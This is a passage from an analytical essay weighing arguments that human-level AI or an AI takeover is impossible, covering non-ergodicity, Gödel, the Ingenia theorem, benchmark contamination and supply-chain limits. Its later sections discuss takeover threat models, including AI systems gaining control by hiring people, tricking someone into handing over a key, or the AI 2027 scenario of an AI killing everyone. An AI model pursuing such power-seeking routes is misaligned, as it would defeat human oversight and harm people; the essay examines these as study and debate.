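so across all players wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ of the original sum. That is a loss of 10% in two rounds, or about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average player will have about $13,150, but a typical player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, will have about 52 cents. Only about one player in seven will have made any money, and a few fantastically lucky ones pull up the average.

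Machine learning depends on averages. A learning program adjusts itself to make the following number small:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the program's answer to example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference. The result is the program's average penalty on $n$ past examples, which is a good guide to future performance if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so future examples never come from the same distribution as past ones. They conclude that no training data can adequately sample human intelligence.

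The gamble doesn't support this conclusion. Machine learning has difficulty with rules that change, but the gamble is non-ergodic even though its rules never change. A page of arithmetic describes it completely, and the average change per round in the logarithm of a player's wealth is the same in one long game as across all players. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems.

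When the rules do change, the mathematics shows only that a program is no longer guaranteed to do well, though it still may. People have no such guarantee either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic events without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. They also hold that the mind is entirely physical, so at least one physical object can do this, which makes it harder to explain why no machine ever could.

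### Could a computer simulate a brain?

The strongest reply to the argument is that if a brain is a physical system, and a computer can simulate any physical system, then a computer can simulate a brain.

The idea grew out of the Church-Turing thesis of the 1930s, which holds that Turing's idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, in which a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

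Quantum mechanics supplies the recipe. To find the state of an isolated system at time $t$, a physicist applies the operator

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

to its starting state. $H$, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. So anyone who knew the Hamiltonian and the starting state of a brain, and had a powerful enough quantum computer, could calculate what the brain would do.

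Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture. They also argue that nobody could get the information needed to copy a brain, because it contains roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, which makes it impossible to measure its starting state or write down its Hamiltonian. They are probably right about this too, at least for a copy that tracks every particle.

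But the halting problem is a different kind of barrier from the one in the book. Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as the "in-practice unobtainability of the relevant models", and write that they don't claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once someone knows its equations and starting state. A shortage of measurements may last forever, but it isn't a mathematically proven limit. The halting problem is one, because even someone who knew everything about every program couldn't write one that solves it.

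They also object that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one possible history and would not predict the open world around it. The same is true of a person, since nobody has a predictive model of the whole world in their head. If a simulated brain coped with the world as well as the original did, it would meet the book's definition of human-level AI.

Some defenders of AI rely on a theorem instead of physics. In the late 1980s mathematicians proved that a large enough neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, a suitable network exists. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training would ever find that network, and that real situations don't stay within fixed bounds. They are right about the theorem.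 Like Deutsch's principle, it suggests that a suitable program exists without showing that anyone can find it. People who think human-level AI is possible therefore lack a proof, but Landgrebe and Smith need to show that nobody will ever find such a program.

### "No known model" and "no possible model"

Rapaport thinks the book shows at most that human-level AI is practically impossible with current mathematics. He separates the claim that there are no known methods for modelling complex systems from the claim that there could never be any. The book surveys known methods in detail and explains why each one falls short. This is evidence for the first claim, but the argument depends on the second. Rapaport found nothing in the book comparable to Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable.

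Landgrebe and Smith rule out new methods on the grounds that the best minds of the past, including physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that such an advance would never come, and that nobody has a promising proposal today. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. Simon Newcomb argued against flying machines in much the same way.

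Landgrebe and Smith (2024) replied to both critics. They wrote that mathematics can describe only regularities, and that this restriction almost certainly lies in the biology of human mathematical ability. This weakens their case. If the limit is biological, their claim is about human mathematicians, and it doesn't follow that no model exists or that a machine couldn't find one. In 2026 they extended the claim to mathematics that people create with the help of computers, but they gave no proof of that either.

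### Does AI need to copy the brain?

Rapaport also rejects the premise that human-level AI requires emulating the brain. AI researchers want a machine that can do what a brain does, though it may work differently. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough.

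A model can be useful without being complete. Every model leaves things out, and someone flying a hot-air balloon is better off ignoring its individual atoms. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide, but Rapaport would accept cars that have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

Landgrebe and Smith replied to Rapaport that perfection plays no part in their argument. They say that people have no idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, not even the intelligence of a parrot that masters an unfamiliar situation while looking for food. This fits poorly with *Why machines do not understand* (2023), where they say that machines can partially emulate the mind as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Weather forecasts are wrong fairly often, but they are good enough to plan a harvest around.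 If partial emulations of the mind exist, we need to know how good they can become. No upper limit follows from the book's premises, and the later papers don't derive one.

Simon points out that nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it might be possible to build something with human-level intelligence even if it is impossible to copy a particular person's brain. A longer paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which people used to make music even though the machines couldn't reproduce every nuance of a human drummer.

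Simon also questions how well people deal with complexity. We can't predict next month's weather, so we pack both sunscreen and an umbrella. Most investors don't beat the stock market. If dealing with complexity means getting by with rules of thumb, Simon sees no reason why a computer couldn't do it. If it means mastering complex systems, people can't do it either. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that this defeats the argument Simon attributed to them, but said that the argument wasn't theirs. They gave other examples of what they believe no machine could do, such as looking after young children in a playground or silencing a heckler with a witty reply.

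Simon mostly accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody can fully model the most complex systems, but he thinks good approximations are easier to find than the book suggests. No exact formula describes how several bodies move under one another's gravity, yet NASA's approximations were good enough to steer a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away.

The premise that engineers need a predictive model of whatever they build also looks doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith repeat it in their 2024 reply, but the same article says no mathematical model exists of how friction slows a car or aeroplane tyre. Engineers make tyres anyway and test them. The article also quotes Landgrebe likening the development of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its designers tried different data and network designs until something worked. If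 engineers can build AlphaFold that way, the lack of a theory of intelligence makes human-level AI harder to build but not impossible. Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory. Landgrebe and Smith reply that engineers can't imitate evolution because nobody has a mathematical model of it, but this reply relies on the same disputed premise.

Simon thinks that software can itself be a complex system. While a neural network is learning, its internal settings keep changing, and it often gets stuck in a solution that depends on where it started, which is non-ergodic behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answer that software can produce output like that of a complex system without being one. That may be true, but people who worry about a takeover are worried about what AI systems will do, and a good enough imitation of intelligence would be as dangerous as the real thing.

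Simon ends his review by saying that he is "still afraid".

### The case against benchmarks

Many people think that AI systems' high scores on tests of reasoning and expert knowledge already refute the argument. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own software tests. The best AI systems have scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that experts checked by hand.

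In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that they had seen the answers during training (contamination). When SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that uses private code to limit contamination, came out in 2025, leading models scored only about 23% on it. Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap in scores.

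Of the two flaws OpenAI found, contamination raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The 138 audited problems were ones that a model had failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit shows that the scores were a poor measure of ability, but it is less clear that they were too high overall.

The problem goes beyond programming. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which some commercial models could guess a wrong answer option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect such contamination. AI systems that grade other systems' answers tend to prefer longer ones. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately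 tested many versions of a model and published only the best. All of this fits Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

These are good reasons to distrust benchmark scores, but Landgrebe and Smith admit that they are not evidence that human-level AI is impossible. Their thesis covers every machine, present or future, while the audits covered a few tests of a few systems. As they say, a broken instrument can't establish whether an ability is present or absent. They also acknowledge that models still make measurable but smaller gains on tests that resist contamination.

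### The proofs of October and November 2026

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with constantly renewed problems, kept out of the training data, will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

Computer scientists had been trying to settle this conjecture since 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is extremely hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis,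 again produced with AI, followed in November. That conjecture, about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

Nobody had found these proofs before, so they could not have been in the training data. The other complaints about benchmarks don't apply either, because a proof checker doesn't give higher scores to long or confident answers, and a flawed test can't make a false theorem true. Taken literally, the prediction is wrong, and so is Landgrebe and Smith's claim that ChatGPT "can respond only to prompts pertaining to the contents of its training material", if they mean it to cover language models in general.

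They could reply that the symbols, definitions and many of the techniques in the proofs were familiar from the training data. But any proof by a human mathematician also builds on what others have written. By that standard, almost nothing a machine could write would count as absent from its training, and the prediction would rule out very little.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better defence in the book. They accept that AI can beat people in settings with fixed rules and clear limits, and give the example of AlphaGo, which defeated the best human players of the board game Go. Mathematics resembles Go in that a program can check whether a proof is correct and signal success to the AI system. No program can do that for caring for a child or negotiating a treaty. Mathematics is much broader than a board game, since mathematicians have to invent new objects as well as choose among permitted moves,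 but its rules and limits are still far clearer than those of child care or diplomacy. So the proofs don't refute the claim that machines will never match people across the whole range of human tasks, but they do leave it with less support, because it can no longer rest on a general inability to deal with anything new.

Landgrebe and Smith argued from the limits of human mathematical ability that nobody will ever find the mathematics needed to model a brain. Machines have now proved theorems that defeated human mathematicians for decades, so those limits no longer determine what mathematics we will have in a hundred years. However, neither proof models a complex system, and the revolution that Smith described has not happened.

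Landgrebe and Smith could also appeal to their definition of intelligence, which they take from the philosopher Max Scheler. On this definition, a creature behaves intelligently when it responds suitably to a new situation, suddenly and without trial and error. A machine that found a proof by trying thousands of approaches would not qualify, however good the proof. But the definition would also exclude a mathematician who fills notebooks with failed attempts, and a machine that took over a power grid by trial and error would still control the grid, even if it didn't count as intelligent.

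None of this shows that an AI takeover is likely. A system that can prove theorems about prime numbers doesn't thereby control anything.

### From "no human-level AI" to "no machine rule"

Even if human-level AI is impossible, the book's argument still depends on the premise that only such an AI could get people to help it. The book also considers only the Singularity, and a slow takeover could happen without one. In their reply to Simon, Landgrebe and Smith add that seeking power requires a will, which they say computers can never have. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland agrees with them about general intelligence but rejects their conclusion in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*. Rapaport makes a similar remark in passing. The book's examples of machine failure are misunderstanding a pun and answering a cry for help with a routine question, and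 he points out that a machine that did both might still rule the world.

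## Do computability and complexity theory rule out human-level AI?

Several people have tried to derive the impossibility of human-level AI from the mathematics of computation, but nobody has succeeded. Landgrebe and Smith had no theorem comparable to Turing's on the halting problem. Two other arguments start from correct theorems. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose relied on Gödel's theorem of 1931, and a team led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij relied on a 2022 result about machine learning. Both arguments go wrong when they apply the theorem to human beings.

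### Five kinds of limit

People who say that a machine "can't" do something may have quite different limits in mind. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the objections to language models into five classes, according to what they imply about human-level language:

1. It is uncomputable, so no program could produce it, however fast the computer.
2. It is computable but intractable, because any program would need time or memory that grows too fast with the size of the problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected this because thinking seems to require solving the "frame problem", which is to work out what an event changes and what it leaves alone.
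3. It is unlearnable. A suitable program exists and would run fast enough, but no language model could arrive at it by training on a feasible amount of data.
4. Language models can't represent it, so no amount of training would help. Critics who call them "stochastic parrots" compare them to older programs that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Those programs can't add two numbers of arbitrary length.
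5. It is not a computational process at all, so attributing it to a program is a category error. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

Guerzhoy found that many objections are about learning, even when they sound like stronger claims. One example is LeCun's complaint that language models have no model of the world. A large enough neural network could represent such a model, so the objection is really about whether it can learn one from text.

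A limit on what language models can represent applies to one design, so it doesn't support a claim about all AI. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that an early neural network with a single layer cannot compute certain simple functions, but networks with more layers can. A category error doesn't rule out takeover either, if a machine can produce the same behaviour by some other process.

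Some of these objections led to testable predictions. Bender and Koller wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond the language model GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. GPT-3 could do it the same year.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem implies that human mathematical ability is uncomputable, and Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. People still use it. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), for example, lists it among the reasons to reject the view that the mind is a computer.

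Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ proved $G$, it would contradict itself. So $F$ can't prove $G$, and since that is what $G$ states, $G$ is true.

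Lucas and Penrose apply this to people roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a computer program could prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove. The program amounts to a formal system, $F$.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence $G$ that $F$ cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true.
4. The mathematician has therefore established something that $F$ cannot prove, which contradicts the assumption.
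5. The same reasoning works against any other program, so no program can match a human mathematician.

Programmers can't escape by adding $G$ to the axioms, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

The standard reply is that the third step assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional statement:

$$F \text{ is consistent} \;\Rightarrow\; G \text{ is true}.$$

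$F$ can also prove that if $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. But by assumption $F$ is equivalent to the mathematician's reasoning, and Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The argument therefore works only if human reasoners are consistent and know that they are.

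History gives little reason to assume this. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, spent years building a system of axioms for arithmetic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him, showing that it contained a contradiction. If human reasoning also contains a contradiction, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it, and the second step fails. If it is consistent but nobody can establish that, the third step fails. Either way, the mathematician could still be equivalent to a program.

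The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make him less intelligent than the rest of us. A program's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence is a similar limitation.

Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to ordinary computers. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that human thought may be some kind of computation, but not one a Turing machine could perform. If the brain exploits some unusual physical process, engineers might one day build a machine that exploits it too. The limit would also matter for takeover only if taking over required the ability that computers supposedly lack. Gödel's theorem applied to the programs that proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and it did not prevent those proofs.

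Gödel proved that no consistent formal system whose axioms can be listed by an algorithm can prove every truth of arithmetic. His theorem doesn't imply that people can do better.

### Intractable problems

The other argument concerns what a computer can do in a reasonable time. Suppose you are planning a party for up to 100 people, with rules such as "Ann, Ben or Cat must come" and "Ben, Dan and Eve can't all come." Each person is either invited or not, so there are $2^{100}$ possible guest lists, or about $10^{30}$. You could check any one list against the rules quickly, but a computer that checked a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

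Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Many SAT puzzles can be solved easily, but no known method is fast for all of them. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A running time of $2^n$ is not fast in this sense, because it doubles with each added guest.

A problem is "NP-hard" if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for SAT and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though Guerzhoy notes that this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven. Arguments that AI is intractable generally depend on P ≠ NP or a slightly stronger assumption.

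### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and therefore that a computer could in principle think as people do. They argue that building such a system by machine learning is intractable. Any AI system that engineers produce in the next few decades will therefore be a "decoy", which may look human but will go wrong in an enormous number of situations.

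They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can collect as many examples as there is time for of how people behave in different situations, with no errors in the data. Any learning method is available, including methods that nobody has invented yet. There is also a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$, no larger than some limit $K$, such that

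$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $s$ is a situation, described by a string of $n$ zeros and ones. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation $s$. The fraction is the chance that a randomly picked behaviour looks human, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. The margin can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

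That is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of which would be human-like in any given situation. Choosing at random would look human 1% of the time. If describing a situation takes $n = 100$ digits and the required margin over random choice is $1/n^2$, a program passes by looking human 1.01% of the time. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program often enough, not on every attempt.

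To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues compare it with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw as many examples as you like from some source of data. Each example is a string of digits, $x$, with a label, $y$, that is either 0 or 1. You also have a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of at most a given size predicts the label correctly every time.
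- No program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss.

Perfect-vs-Chance asks which of two cases holds, and it is hard even though the cases are far apart. Its difficulty follows from a proof by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. The proof settled a long-standing question.

The rest of the proof is a reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could use the solution to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly too:

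1. Assume that Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the data from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat each string $x$ as a "situation" and each label $y$ as the "behaviour".
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, repeated runs of the method will eventually find a program that beats chance. Even if only one run in 100 succeeded, 500 runs would give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. If no program of the right size can beat chance, the method can't find one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with high probability. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

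### Human data and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second step of the reduction is flawed. The proof assumes that Ingenia's method can learn human behaviour, but the reduction applies the method to data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still be useless on this data, just as someone can learn French without being able to read coded messages. If the method fails on the Perfect-vs-Chance data, there is no contradiction, and the proof fails.

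The detailed version of the proof avoids this problem by requiring the method to work for any source of data. That makes the proof valid, but it is then no longer about learning to behave like a person. It shows that, under the usual assumptions, no fast method can learn from every source of data that some small, efficient program could predict. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

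He also shows that the proof would rule out things engineers have already done. No step of the proof uses any fact about people, so every step still works if you replace "how people behave" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Learning to classify ImageNet photographs should then be intractable too, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

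A defender could answer that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas intractability concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem. That answer doesn't apply to another of Guerzhoy's examples, in which a program has to learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, where "dark" means an average brightness below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that this task is intractable too, although the rule requires only an average, and doubling the number of pixels only doubles the work.

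The underlying mistake is to treat one problem as hard because it belongs to a family that contains hard ones. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, any method for an NP-hard problem will be slow or wrong on some inputs, but it may do very well on the ones people care about.

The party shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every rule involves only two people, such as "Ann or Ben must come" and "Ben and Cat can't both come." This special case, called 2-SAT, is easy to solve. If you leave Ann out, Ben has to come, so Cat has to stay at home, and you follow the consequences until they run out or contradict each other. If there is a contradiction, you start again with Ann on the list, and if that fails too, no guest list works. You never have to go through the $2^{100}$ possibilities. With three people in a rule, leaving Ann out may still leave a choice between Ben and Cat,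 and the choices multiply.

Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and colleagues make the same mistake about human behaviour as someone who calls a 2-SAT puzzle, an easy special case of SAT, intractable because SAT is NP-hard. As he says, nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the easy cases either.

Complexity theory does set some practical limits on AI, although *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. A secret key of 256 binary digits has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and no AI system will ever try them all. But this limit doesn't protect much by itself, because a system that needed the key could look for a weakness in the encryption or trick someone into handing the key over.

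### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would have to use facts about human behaviour, which is highly structured. People follow the rules of chess when they play it, and mostly follow a grammar when they write. This kind of structure makes learning possible. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. A method does better than others only if its built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, suit the problems it is used on. For example, the network that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. The repaired proof would have to show that no learning method can have biases that suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy knows of no proof of that, though he allows that we may never find the right biases.

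Van Rooij and colleagues' only restriction on the data is that a computer must be able to generate examples quickly. This isn't enough, because a computer can also quickly generate gibberish, or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it.

A more promising defence is that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including a hash function, so some human behaviour is that hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this would save the proof. If the training data include the intermediate steps, or a program for the procedure, learning it may become easy. If they include only the inputs and outputs of a secret procedure, the problem may well be impossible, but it isn't interesting, because a person who saw only the same data couldn't learn the procedure either.

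The theorem also seems to conflict with what language models already do. If the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word, a program that picked at random from 50,000 words would be right 0.002% of the time. Language models do far better than that on text they have never seen. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard, and they cite careful tests in which such systems behaved differently from people. Those tests may be right, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still beat chance by a wide margin.

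A machine could be dangerous without behaving like a person or copying the brain. A program could fail Ingenia's test and still be extremely capable.

In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article for psychologists that treats the theorem as established and does not discuss the objection. Their wording is also stronger. The 2024 paper was mainly about the next few decades and the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, while the 2026 article says the Sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. Since the Sun has billions of years left, this comes close to "never". The article offers no new proof for the stronger claim. Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

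### The argument from evolution

If the mind is physical, then a physical process produced human intelligence, which is some evidence against any claim that producing it is intractable.

Guerzhoy poses a dilemma for the claim that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Evolution produced such creatures, so if the claim is true, either P = NP, and problems that look intractable are tractable, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

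To see what "exponentially unlikely" means, suppose evolution had to find one workable design among $2^{1000}$ by trying them at random. Even after $10^{50}$ tries, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth, its chance of success would have been around 1 in $10^{251}$. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe evolution got that lucky. A less drastic option is to drop the assumption that the problem was intractable. Instead of trying designs at random, evolution kept small improvements and built on them, which can work quickly when useful designs lie close to other useful designs.

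One objection is that we would not be here if evolution had failed, so we can't infer from our own existence how often evolution succeeds. Perhaps intelligence is a freak event that happened once in a vast universe. The argument that cosmic rays prove particle accelerators safe had a similar gap. The objection is logically sound, but anyone who uses it to defend intractability has to accept an accident of the size just described.

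Van Rooij and two other members of the team had considered evolution before they published the theorem. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three theories of how people manage to think quickly enough. According to all three, evolution produced a mind that can do so. The paper concludes that this only moves the problem, because the theories then have to explain how evolution found such a mind in the time available. That is a fair criticism of the theories, but it doesn't show that evolution faced an intractable problem. If a theory implies that it did, the most likely explanation is that the theory is missing something.

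A better defence of the Ingenia theorem is that evolution, unlike Ingenia, didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so it could have produced human intelligence even if learning from such examples were hopeless. But children do something much closer to Ingenia's task. They learn to speak and behave like the people around them in a few years, largely from examples. In the New York Times in 2023, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors criticised language models by contrasting them with children, who acquire a language rapidly from very little data. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim that children succeed because of innate structure. If that claim is right, a system with the right inductive biases can learn human behaviour, and children are one such system.

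This shows only that a physical process can produce human-level intelligence without exponential luck, and even that assumes our own evolution did not depend on such luck. The process may still be very hard to repeat. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and a problem can be mathematically tractable but far too expensive for any company or government to solve. The example of the brain also does not show that an ordinary computer could do the same job, though anyone who denies that it could needs an argument like Penrose's to explain why.

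Guerzhoy says that finding a flaw in the proof does not show that anyone will build human-level AI. He also doubts that mathematics will settle the question in advance. If engineers ever build a system with human-level language, he expects them to demonstrate it before anyone has proved it possible.

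## Could material limits or human resistance defeat any AI, however capable?

Material limits and human resistance could make an AI takeover slow and difficult, but nobody has shown that they would defeat every possible AI. Most obstacles sceptics name are features of today's economy, or rules that governments and companies could change. Some would make it very hard for an AI to kill everyone but would do much less to stop it from gaining control.

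### Does a takeover require human-like intelligence?

Even if human-level AI is impossible, a takeover might not require it. A ruler who can't look after young children or silence a heckler, two of Landgrebe and Smith's examples, can employ someone who can. A takeover requires only enough ability to gain and keep control, and AI systems might make up for missing abilities with speed, numbers, narrow strengths or human helpers.

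Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that a superintelligent AI would take over the world. One of his readers imagined AI systems that never become smarter than humans but think hundreds of times faster, never tire, and work together in millions of copies. Lee answered that a million such systems could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

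A simple formula shows how much this matters. If AI systems think $s$ times as fast as people, a project takes

$$T = \frac{T_{\text{thinking}}}{s} + T_{\text{physical}}.$$

Suppose a rocket needs five years of thinking and five years of building and testing. With $s = 100$, the project takes 5.05 years instead of ten, and even faster thinking cannot bring it below five. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

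Another reader replied that engineers build skyscrapers to new designs without first watching prototypes collapse, because they have good models and long records of past tests. On this view, AI systems could still need some tests, as long as they needed few enough to stay ahead of people. Lee thinks simulations always rest on simplifying assumptions that somebody has to check against the real thing, and he is probably right about rockets. But many routes to power involve little new hardware. Writing software, trading, negotiating contracts and running an organisation are mostly thinking and communication, so the physical term in the formula is small.

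Uneven ability is a harder limit to judge. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, observes that Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories did not affect his chess. It expects developers to remove the flaws that hurt an AI system at its job and leave the others, so that advanced AI will be especially bad at things nobody designed it for, such as conquering the planet. But it concedes that developers may well train AI systems in many of the skills conquest would take, including strategic planning, getting people to do things and controlling physical systems. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* also expects AI systems that beat experts to be "massively superhuman in some ways but idiots in others". That would be a serious weakness in a system working alone, but several systems could make up for one another's weaknesses, and people could do the tasks that the systems could not.

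Lee doubts that AI systems could recruit those people quickly, because people are most easily persuaded by those they trust, preferably face to face, and an AI system starts with no friends and no way to meet anyone in person. Lee also expects that if a stranger began asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would soon tell them to stop answering. A reader wondered whether large organisations are that good at resisting phishing. An AI system with money could also simply hire people, since most people already do what somebody else wants in return for wages.

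Ruling billions of unpredictable people may require abilities very like ours. If so, someone still has to explain why a group of AI systems and their human employees couldn't together supply those abilities.

### Supply chains and secrecy

Other sceptics accept that AI may become far more intelligent than people but argue that it still couldn't win. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, always assumed that a machine could surpass the best humans. But Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how AI would kill everyone.

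Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligent system called Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh objects that no amount of intelligence would let a machine duplicate the world's supply chains overnight. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that secretly preparing a synchronised worldwide attack would be logistically impossible.

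People who fear AI often compare it to a chess program, which you can be sure will beat you even if you don't know which moves it will play. Kaveh thinks this comparison ignores the friction and material bottlenecks of the physical world. That is a good criticism, because the two sides in chess start with equal armies. The best chess program would lose to an ordinary club player if it started with only its king and pawns. One of Lee's readers defended the comparison by pointing out that AI also beats almost everyone at StarCraft, a war game with hidden information and far more possible moves. But the sides in StarCraft also start evenly matched, and a program can easily practise the game millions of times.

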